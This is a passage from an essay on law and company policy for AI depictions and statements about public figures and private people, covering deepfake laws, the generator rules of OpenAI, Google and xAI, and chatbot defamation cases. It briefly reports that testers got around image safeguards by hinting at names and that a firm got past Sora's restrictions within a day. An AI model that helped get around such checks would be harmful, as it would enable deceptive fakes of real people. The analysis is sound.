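The Commission's case depends on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome in December 2026, and argues that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules more than write new ones. That is a fair argument about X, but the Act covers platforms and search engines, so, as Tech Policy Press explains, it does not reach a separate app whose only function is to undress people.

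### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the European ban

The United States has focused on publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is genuine or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

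The law covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic image, so it does not apply to cartoons. The image must also show nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most pictures of people in bikinis and therefore probably a large share of what Grok posted. If the person depicted is an adult, the crime does not cover a depiction that is "a matter of public concern". A defendant might use this exception to defend a sexual fake of a senator, but the argument ought to fail in most cases, because public interest in a senator's conduct does not extend to an act that never happened.

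Officials, however, could use the removal duty against critics. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would remove lawful material to be safe, and the law gives the person who posted it no procedure to contest a removal. The law does not entitle a politician to have a picture of them napping taken down, but a platform rushing to meet the deadline may remove it without checking closely.

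The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which make nude or sexual pictures out of ordinary photographs. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits placing on the market or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent must be for that particular generation, so posting a holiday photograph does not count. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

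A provider breaks the ban by building a system to make the prohibited material, or by offering one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second case can apply to a general-purpose tool like Grok. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Users who deploy a system break the ban only if they use it to make this material. The ban does not cover edits that expose no more of the intimate parts, such as adjusting the colours of an existing nude.

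The European text does not distinguish between a prime minister and a teacher, and the clause on adults has no exception for satire or public concern. It covers only "realistic" material, which leaves room for caricature. Like the American law, it may not cover bikini pictures, because they do not show intimate parts. Regulators will have to decide how to treat transparent clothing and poses that are obviously sexual but not explicit.

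NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began. Together the ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted with deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these tools.

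The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €70,000. Blocking the sites, or cutting them off from app stores and payment companies, would probably do more than fining them.

### A right in one's own likeness

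Most fakes that embarrass people are not sexual, and the laws above don't protect a teacher whose pupils make a realistic video of the teacher drunk in class. Some legislators want to give everyone a right over their own face and voice. This would go further than the American right of publicity, which mainly protects the commercial value of a person's identity.

Denmark's government proposed such a right in 2025 and planned to add it to the copyright act from 31 March 2026. The draft would ban sharing a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. It exempted caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the material was misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests.

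In the United States, members of both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES bill in April 2025, after a 2024 version lapsed. It would let individuals control highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness and require online services to remove unauthorised ones once notified. Its exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody do not cover sexually explicit replicas. Companies would be liable for a tool only if it was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of particular people, so they would mostly avoid liability for general image models.

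Both proposals cover officials as well as private people, so without the satire exception a president could forbid every realistic parody of himself. Even with the exception, a platform that receives a complaint has to decide whether a video of the prime minister snoring is satire, and removing the video is the safer choice. The teacher's case is easier, since pupils who make a fake video of a drunken lesson can rarely claim to be criticising anyone in power. Limiting the likeness right to people outside public life would avoid most of these problems, but it would give people a reason to dispute who belongs in that group.

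### When the government alters the picture

Citizens normally direct satire at the people who govern them, but in January 2026 the White House directed it at Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and activist in Minnesota. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest at a church against immigration enforcement. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House then posted an altered version in which she was weeping. According to the Associated Press (2026), the caption called her a "far-left agitator". The American Prospect reports that the alteration also darkened her skin.

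NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the picture as highly realistic, with no watermark or label. When The Intercept (2026) asked about it, the White House pointed to a post by a spokesperson, Kaelan Dorr, who wrote that "the memes will continue". Google's detection tool first indicated that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI, but a later test classified it as authentic. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day.

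She has little recourse under American law. She is an activist who chose to protest, so a court would probably treat her as a limited-purpose public figure. Whoever altered the photograph knew that she had not cried, but she would still have to show that a picture of her in tears damaged her reputation. The federal government also has not waived its immunity from libel claims. Laws on sexual images do not apply, and if she sued under a likeness law, the White House could argue that the picture was satire.

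A consent rule for edits handles the case much better. Levy Armstrong plainly did not agree to the edit, so nobody has to decide whether she is a public figure or whether the picture is funny. There is a good argument for making the rule stricter when the user is a government. Unfair pictures of officials are worth tolerating because citizens need to be able to criticise power, and that reason does not apply to an official who humiliates someone the state has just arrested.

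### People briefly in the news

Levy Armstrong was already an activist, but other people enter the news without seeking it. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis on 7 January, Grok put a bikini on a picture of her body, according to Indicator. Good could not consent or object, and American defamation law does not protect the dead. Federal officers later killed Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis, which led to what Fortune calls a deluge of AI-edited images from across the political spectrum. Some people also dismissed genuine videos of Pretti's earlier confrontation with immigration officers as fake.

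News coverage gives the public a reason to discuss what someone did in a particular event, but it does not make the rest of that person's life public. A cartoon about the church protest is fair comment on Levy Armstrong, whereas a realistic fake of her at home with her family would have nothing to do with the protest. Companies could treat a briefly newsworthy person as public only in connection with that event, although it might be hard for a model to determine where the event ends. Time makes this harder, because a model may retain a bystander's name and face long after the public has forgotten them.

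Even an edit meant to reveal the truth can hurt a bystander. Some opponents of immigration enforcement used AI to "unmask" officers who had covered their faces. The photograph doesn't show the features under the mask, so the software invents them. The resulting face may not be recognisable as the officer's and may resemble an uninvolved person, whom nobody would think to ask for consent.

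## Company rules for images, video and voices of public figures

Image models have learned the faces of presidents and film stars, so a user can ask for a picture of one by name without uploading anything. A company can refuse such requests, allow them unless the person has opted out, or allow them only if the person has opted in. OpenAI has tried all three since 2023 and published its reasons for each. By late 2025, its main competitors had mostly settled on allowing depictions of public figures. The rules described here apply all year, and some companies add stricter ones before elections.

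### OpenAI's move from refusal to an opt-out

In October 2023 OpenAI tried to stop its image model DALL·E 3 from drawing any public figure. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests on to the model, either refused them or took out the name. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document about the model's risks and safeguards, gives the example of a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, in which ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader". An early version of the model sometimes drew the famous person anyway, so OpenAI added a longer list of blocked names and a filter that checked finished images for public figures.

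These measures mostly worked. OpenAI picked 500 requests from trial users that were likely to produce public figures, and when it ran them, only about 0.7% still did. ChatGPT or the image system refused 62.8%, and the rest produced pictures without a public figure. Testers could sometimes still get a picture of a famous person by hinting at who it was.

The reasons OpenAI gave for the policy were the risk of disinformation and the ethics of depicting people without their consent. But the policy left no room for satire. It ruled out even a cartoon of the prime minister asleep at a public meeting, which nobody would mistake for news.

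OpenAI abandoned the policy in March 2025, when it gave GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, the ability to make images itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduces the generator, which could produce photorealistic pictures and alter uploaded ones. It could also draw many public figures from a text prompt, and OpenAI chose to allow this for adult figures. The company still tried to block realistic images of famous children, and its rules on erotic, hateful and violent images applied no matter who was in the picture. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI wrote that the change could help "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

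Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision further in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). OpenAI wanted the same policy for everyone and did not want to judge who was "important enough" to need protection, so it let people decide for themselves. Jang also wrote that staff would ask whether anyone really needed better meme tools, given that the same memes could hurt people. Jang thought this was the wrong question because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases.

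That is a good argument for allowing cartoons but a weaker one for allowing realistic fakes, because the user enjoys the fake while it harms the person depicted and anyone who believes it. Companies also hear from users who enjoy a tool much more easily than from strangers who were fooled by its output.

An opt-out requires the person depicted to know that the tool exists and can draw them, and to find the form. A prime minister has staff to do this, but a town councillor whose face a model has learned from news photographs may never hear of the opt-out. OpenAI also stated no exception for people in power, so a president could, at least on paper, use the form to stop cartoons as well as realistic fakes. Whether officials should have that power is disputed.

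### Consent for video

OpenAI was always stricter about video. Its video generator Sora, released in December 2024, removed the names of public figures from prompts, as DALL·E 3 had done. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) also prohibited using another person's likeness without permission, and at first only some users could upload pictures of people.

The Sora app of September 2025 replaced this with an opt-in. People could record a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character", for other users to put in videos. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes the controls. A character included the person's voice as well as their appearance. That person decided who could use it, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts. An optional setting limited embarrassing situations, and a prime minister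 who had signed up could probably have used it to prevent a video of the sleeping scene. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who had not signed up.

For seven months OpenAI had opposite defaults for pictures and videos of public figures. Users could generate a picture of a senator in ChatGPT unless the senator had objected, but could generate a video in Sora only if the senator had agreed. OpenAI told Columbia Journalism Review that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. Sound and movement do make a fake more convincing, but a fake still picture of a politician taking a bribe can also do plenty of damage, so this reason doesn't easily justify such a large difference between the two products.

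Sora's opt-in rule made political satire almost impossible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his own character available, but few politicians would volunteer to be mocked. Those who did could delete the videos they disliked, leaving mainly flattering ones.

It also had gaps. Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, got around the restrictions within a day of the app's release. Users made realistic videos of dead people, who can neither opt in nor object, including one of Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store. After the actor Bryan Cranston led complaints, OpenAI and entertainment industry representatives promised stronger safeguards for the voices and likenesses of people who had not opted in, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports.

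OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026. It had announced the closure on 24 March, one day after publishing its account of the safety controls. The reasons were money and computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a company that was short of processing capacity and wanted to concentrate on business products, so the closure is not evidence that the opt-in had failed. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the version that outside developers could build into their own products. OpenAI also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

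### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November, have no separate rule for public figures or officials. They forbid using anyone's likeness, including photorealistic images and voices, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also ban impersonation, defamation, harassment and intimate images made without consent.

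Under this rule, the form of the depiction matters more than who is in it. A cartoon of the sleeping prime minister or the challenger is fine. A picture of either that looks like a press photograph breaks the rule if the person shown has not agreed to it and viewers could take it as real. A photorealistic but obviously absurd scene would probably be acceptable. A cloned voice is harder to make safe, because a listener who joins halfway through has only the words to judge whether it is real.

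OpenAI's rule resembles the reasonable-reader test that American courts apply to satire. But it is stricter than American law, because OpenAI can suspend a user's account without proof of actual malice or harm to reputation.

OpenAI does treat candidates specially under a different rule, which bans using its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the ban applies to every user, not just official campaigns, and includes fake endorsements and deceptive synthetic media. OpenAI's reason is that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. Hundreds of cartoons of a challenger might count as a campaign, though a single cartoon would not. Hundreds of cartoons of a prime minister who was not standing again might be allowed, unless they amounted to a campaign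 against the prime minister's party. The rule may therefore protect challengers more than some people in office, although OpenAI probably did not intend that.

It is unclear whether the opt-out form still exists. OpenAI's guidance of July 2025 linked to it, and Columbia Journalism Review described it as available that October. The usage policies of November 2026 do not mention it. Neither do OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the image generator released in September, and the *System Card* (2026) for the version before it. Both system cards state that political deepfakes of real people violate OpenAI's policies. If OpenAI applied this rule strictly, few public figures would need to opt out of realistic fakes, but the form would still matter for cartoons.

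OpenAI tested how well its safeguards enforce the policies by giving them requests designed to produce forbidden images. In the political category, the larger of the two Images 2.5 models showed the user a forbidden image 0.35% of the time, compared with 1.06% for the previous generator. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two. The percentages fit a test of about 280 requests, in which case the new model let one forbidden image through and the old one let through three.

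Outside tests give a much worse impression. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the new generator in October and reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that it made false images about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. In December, NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) that the generator also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders.

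These results may be consistent with OpenAI's. The safeguards blocked only about 9% of OpenAI's political requests. In roughly 90% of cases, the model produced an image that OpenAI's automated grader rated safe, and NewsGuard might have counted some of those images as false. The two organisations also used different requests. But a fake front page of a real newspaper is hard to reconcile with a rule against confusing people about what is authentic, so OpenAI's grader, its filters or both seem to allow more than its written policy does.

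Pictures that circulated around the start of December appeared to show President Trump kissing his assistant Natalie Harp on a golf course. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, found that the woman did not look like Harp and that the images contained an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools. A popular detection website had rated them "93% real". The watermark does not reveal how the user made the pictures. The user might have uploaded a photograph or written a prompt that avoided Trump's name. Whatever the method, OpenAI's tools produced a believable and compromising fake of a sitting president, which the company's policy forbids.

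### One protest scene, six generators

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University compared six companies' image and video generators in October 2025 by asking them to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at the scene of a protest. The table gives the findings for five of the generators, some of the rules that apply to them, and what has changed since.

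| Generator | Result in October 2025 | Rules and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Showed about half of the people | Consent needed for any likeness that could pass as real; newer image models since |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Showed only people who had opted in | Closed in April 2026 |
| Gemini (Google) | Made realistic images of Trump, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo | No impersonation meant to deceive, and no intimate images without consent |
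| Meta AI | Showed everyone except Swift | Meta's rules on bullying apply to images that users post on its platforms |
| Grok (xAI) | Showed everyone | No pornographic depictions of real people; limits on revealing clothing since January 2026 |

Google's Gemini had been among the most restrictive chatbots in the Tow Center's testing until the company released a new image generator that same month. Meta's single refusal may be related to the earlier scandal over sexual fakes of Swift, but one refusal is not enough to tell. Meta's and xAI's likenesses of Zohran Mamdani were poor, so "showed everyone" slightly overstates their results.

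The test provides some evidence that companies did not treat officials or candidates as special categories. ChatGPT drew both Vice President JD Vance and Kamala Harris, who no longer held office. It also drew every candidate in the New York mayoral race, less than a month before the vote. If OpenAI had been blocking sitting officials or candidates as a group, at least some of those requests should have failed.

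ChatGPT's refusal to draw the other half is much harder to explain. Some of those people might have opted out. The filters might also have blocked the protest scene, or detected some names and missed others. Asking for the same people in a neutral scene, such as sitting at a desk, would help to separate these explanations. If ChatGPT drew a person at the desk, the protest was the reason for the earlier refusal, but if it refused again, the reason was probably who the person was.

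A protest is also an odd scene for testing how permissive a company is, because attending one is legal and, for many politicians, not embarrassing. OpenAI had used the same example in its Sora system card ten months earlier, noting that a video of a protest can be legitimate creative work or, with a false claim attached, disinformation. Grok depicted all 15 people at a protest, but that does not prove it would have depicted them taking bribes, although its record makes that easy to believe. The test left out private people, so it cannot show whether well-known people got more or less protection than anyone else. With only 15 people, one changed answer would have moved a company's score by almost seven percentage points.

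Midjourney, another maker of image generators, bans generating images for political campaigns or to influence an election, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Because the rule depends on a picture's purpose, it would cover a flattering portrait on a campaign leaflet as well as a vicious fake. A cartoon of the challenger asleep could break it if the user hoped to turn voters against the challenger, but the same cartoon drawn for fun would not. Midjourney usually cannot know the user's purpose, so the rule must be difficult to enforce before the picture is online.

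Since the Tow Center's test, xAI has announced restrictions on Grok, but not all of them have worked. After restricting depictions of revealing clothing, the company promised to stop deepfakes of celebrities in Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a June check by *Wired* found dozens of new violations within a couple of days.

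The industry as a whole also seems to be becoming more permissive, at least for election fakes. In October 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, repeated its spring tests of six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that only one company had made real improvements to safety.

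## Company rules for text about real people

Companies that restrict photorealistic pictures of a prime minister asleep at a public meeting generally let their chatbots write a poem about it. OpenAI's detailed rules for such text are in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The *Model Spec* gives every rule a level of authority. Users cannot override rules at the two highest levels, called root and system. They can override a user-level rule by explicitly asking for something else, and a guideline even by implication. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate also permits swearing.

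### Mocking verse and criticism

OpenAI's rule against abuse is a user-level rule, which means users can override it. By default, a model should not be gratuitously negative about anyone. If a user complains that a coworker types slowly, the model should sympathise without insulting the coworker. But a user can explicitly ask for ridicule, as long as the result breaks no other rule. The rule against abuse does not distinguish between officials and private people, so a user can get a mocking poem about the prime minister or a schoolteacher.

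That is probably too generous to the teacher's pupils. The Spec's example of acceptable ridicule is a short, balding computer science professor who asks for a roast. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a user who asks to be roasted. Both users, unlike the teacher, have agreed to the joke. If a pupil asked for thirty cruel verses about a named teacher, the abuse rule would give the model little reason to refuse, and OpenAI would have to rely on the ban on harassment in its usage policies.

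Other limits apply whatever the person's status. A root-level rule forbids content that demeans people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or another protected characteristic, so a poem can mock the prime minister for sleeping through a meeting but not for being gay. A system-level rule bars erotica and depictions of non-consensual sex except where the context, such as art or news, makes them appropriate. Jan Böhmermann's poem about President Erdoğan would be a difficult case under that rule because its humor depended on crude sexual insults, and a model would have to decide whether comic verse is art.

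OpenAI also wants its models to follow local law where it deploys them locally, subject to its commitments on human rights. In Thailand, that could mean refusing to insult the king. If the law forces a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user what kind of material is missing and why, so a Thai user would at least know that the law prevented the insult.

OpenAI's rules place few restrictions on criticism of politicians. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, defends intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". A user can ask for a persuasive speech for or against any candidate, as long as it addresses a broad audience. A root-level rule forbids messages meant to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, such as a letter that exploits a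 neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. This rule protects the neighbour but not the mayor, whom the user may attack in a letter to the whole town. OpenAI's usage policies separately ban mass campaign messaging.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, says models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users can change. A model can still take a side when a user asks it to. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

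One change, the value of "care", could still affect the teacher. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Ridicule can hurt a teacher far more than a prime minister, so a model that applied this value well might treat the two poems differently even without a rule about status. How reliably models will do this is unclear. OpenAI concedes that models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

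Anthropic relies more on the judgement of its model, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution lists privacy and creative expression among the values Claude should weigh, and leaves Claude to work out how a prime minister differs from a teacher. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so a satirical poem does not count as a lie. Anthropic's separate usage policy forbids deceptive impersonation.

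Google's policy on prohibited uses allows exceptions for artistic and educational work. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits violations of privacy and of the right of publicity. Both policies are short lists of prohibited uses, and neither sets a separate standard for jokes about officials, so users have to test Gemini or Grok to learn whether it will write a humorous poem about a prime minister.

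### Invented quotations and fake statements

It is reasonable to be more relaxed about a poem than about a photorealistic picture, because readers rarely take verse as evidence that something happened. A model also adds less to what users could do themselves, since far more people can write a rude limerick than can forge a press photograph. OpenAI similarly lets models translate or summarise sensitive material that users supply, on the grounds that users already have it and the extra risk is small.

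These reasons are much weaker for documents that are normally text. Politicians communicate through press releases, resignation letters and written posts, so a well-made fake looks exactly like the real thing, without the distorted hands or impossible shadows that can expose a fake image. A model can also copy a politician's habits of speech, which most forgers would struggle to do well, particularly in a foreign language. A fake press release announcing that the prime minister is resigning because of a sleep disorder could do more damage than any picture of the nap.

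Imitating a politician's voice can be harmless or deceptive depending on the setting. A sketch in which the prime minister addresses parliament from under a duvet is obviously comedy. If the same prime minister says "I was only resting my eyes" in what looks like a news report, many readers will believe it, because politicians often say such things. Someone can also copy a believable line from an absurd sketch into a post without the rest of the sketch. The *Dallas Observer* published invented quotations from a real judge alongside absurd details such as shackles and pineapple juice, and still fooled some readers.

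OpenAI's rules allow a wide range of text about real people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and a request for a fictional speech is such an instruction. Under the 2025 Spec, models should assume good intentions in most cases when a user's purpose is unclear, and should never ask about the purpose just to decide whether to refuse. Someone who asks for a press release from the prime minister's office might be a novelist, a trainee press officer or a forger, and the model will normally have to treat each of them as a novelist.

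Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should refuse if the user reveals an illicit purpose. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster, and the model declines but offers legitimate help with the claim. OpenAI relies on its usage policies for most other misuse, reasoning that a model has no access to what happens to its output. OpenAI can suspend the account of a user who forges a statement, but the statement may already have spread by then.

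A rule based on format would work better than one based on the user's purpose. The model could still write speeches, sketches and parodies featuring any politician, but a document with a realistic letterhead, date and press contact would need some feature that kept it from passing as genuine. For example, the model could make every paragraph of a fictional resignation statement by the prime minister absurd, so that a forger could not use any extract. This rule would inconvenience a trainee press officer practising such statements, but the trainee could use an invented prime minister instead.

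Private people need this protection at least as much as officials do, because they have no press office to issue a denial. If a pupil uses a chatbot to write a fake email in which a teacher admits to sleeping through a meeting, the head of the school may believe it before the teacher has seen it.

### Private facts

A person's status matters most clearly in OpenAI's privacy rule, which is at root level. Models must refuse to reveal anyone's private or sensitive details, even those a web search would find. They should share facts about public figures that are already generally known, as long as repeating them is unlikely to do harm.

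The Spec illustrates the rule with a user in Toronto who asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and refusing would break the Spec. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline. For private people, the Spec allows a list of local estate agents with their business contact details. By the same reasoning, a model could give a parent a teacher's school email address but not the teacher's home address.

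These examples are easy because nobody needs a mayor's personal number to judge how well the mayor governs. The rule works less well for facts that are both private and politically important. If the prime minister keeps falling asleep at meetings, voters have good reason to ask about the prime minister's health. A model can summarise what the prime minister's office has announced, but it is less clear whether it can summarise a newspaper report based on leaked medical records. Disclosure would harm the prime minister, and the rule, taken literally, permits only disclosures that are unlikely to cause harm. The same problem arises with a minister's undeclared house or secret debts.

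The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a publication contributes to a debate of general interest. That seems a better test for officials than harm alone. It would allow questions about an illness that affects the prime minister's work, but not about the illness of the prime minister's child. It would also protect the teacher, whose medical history contributes to no public debate.

Journalists can avoid part of the problem by supplying the documents themselves. The Spec allows models to reformat or summarise private information that a user provides, and gives the example of turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. A reporter could therefore ask for a summary of a leaked file on a minister, but a stalker could also ask for a summary of a file on an ex-partner, unless the stalker revealed an illicit purpose.

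The 2026 revision appears to give privacy more weight. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law and the exposure of private personal information when it explains what root-level rules are for. He considers this a bad change because it reduces the earlier emphasis on physical harm, although most of the key elements remain.

### When a chatbot invents an accusation

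A chatbot can also damage someone's reputation by answering a sincere question with false statements, known as hallucinations. Satire is no defence for these because the user wanted the truth. The 2025 Spec lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the mistakes that OpenAI wants to reduce. In the United States, the person's status determines how much fault they have to prove, but the cases so far have also depended on other things.

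Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first over defamatory statements by a chatbot. A journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely stated that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that Riehl was suspicious and worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation.

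A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had seen the warnings about errors and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. She also found no actual malice, which Walters had to prove because he was a public figure with 1.2 million listeners for each 15 minutes of his show. In any case, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

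Walters's status probably made no difference to the result. Cason found no negligence either, so a private person with the same evidence would also have lost. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would make developers liable for every false statement, however careful they had been. A private plaintiff would need evidence of what a careful developer does and how OpenAI fell short, and Walters had offered none. Goldman points out that even such evidence might not help much, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard.

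Goldman also notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing such cases. That would be harsh on people who are falsely accused in text whose readers are less careful than Riehl. A head teacher who looks up a job applicant and reads about a theft conviction that never happened may interview someone else, and the applicant might never learn why they lost the chance at the job.

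Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had more success suing Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot. The settlement set no legal precedent, and hiring Starbuck does not protect other people whom the chatbot might falsely accuse.

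Starbuck then sued Google for $15 million. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) sets out Starbuck's account. In December 2023 he complained on X that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him for about two months, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent Google's lawyers two letters in the summer of 2025. Over the next nine weeks, he says, Google's models produced 22 more false statements, including that he had shot a man in the leg and that people had accused him of raping a minor. Some involved a nonexistent ex-wife. Google does not claim that any of the statements are true.

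Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown damage, publication to anyone else or actual malice. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the company also accused him of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the statements. Judge Meghan Adams rejected the motion on 24 July 2026. Unlike Walters, Starbuck could point to a person who had read the false statement that he took part in the Capitol riot and seemed to believe it.

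The ruling does not mean Google is liable. At this stage, Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. For this motion, Google had also accepted that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. His claim that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users comes from Google's AI, which he accuses of constantly making things up. Google's records would be a much better source.

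Actual malice is hard to apply to a chatbot because the standard depends on what a speaker knew, and no Google employee wrote these statements. Starbuck's complaints may help him, since a company that has been warned repeatedly cannot easily claim ignorance. But the chatbot's accusations kept changing. If Starbuck wrote to Google that he was not at the Capitol, the company would not learn from that letter that he had never shot anyone, and Adams did not know which statements, if any, Starbuck's letters had identified.

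Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee got a faster response without suing. In the autumn of 2025, someone asked Google's model Gemma whether she had ever been accused of rape. According to a news report reprinted in her office's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), Gemma invented a state trooper who had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Her campaign was in 1998, and no such accusation exists. Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) quotes her complaint that Gemma also supplied links to fake news articles.

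Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, and within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for developers. Google said it had never intended Gemma for factual questions from the public. Developers could still build the model into their own products, so the change limited who would see its false answers but did not correct them. Blackburn called the episode part of a pattern of smearing conservatives. Proof of a deliberate smear would help her establish actual malice if she sued, but one false answer is not proof, since the model might also falsely accuse Democrats of crimes.

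In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private person in Norway, asked ChatGPT about himself. It produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story included true details, such as his home town and the number of his children, that could have convinced a neighbour. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

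Holmen's complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law that requires companies to keep personal data accurate. He does not have to prove actual malice or negligence, and a prime minister could make the same complaint. OpenAI had meanwhile connected ChatGPT to web search, and noyb acknowledged that newer answers no longer called Holmen a murderer. It objected, however, that the false information might remain inside the model. Search is less useful for private people with little written about them online. When ChatGPT has no reliable information about someone like Holmen, it should tell the user so.

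## How a system recognises the person, judges the purpose and responds

When a user asks ChatGPT for a picture that looks like a press photograph of the prime minister asleep at a public meeting, software has to decide within moments whether to make it. Written rules work only as far as the software can apply them.

### From the prompt to the picture

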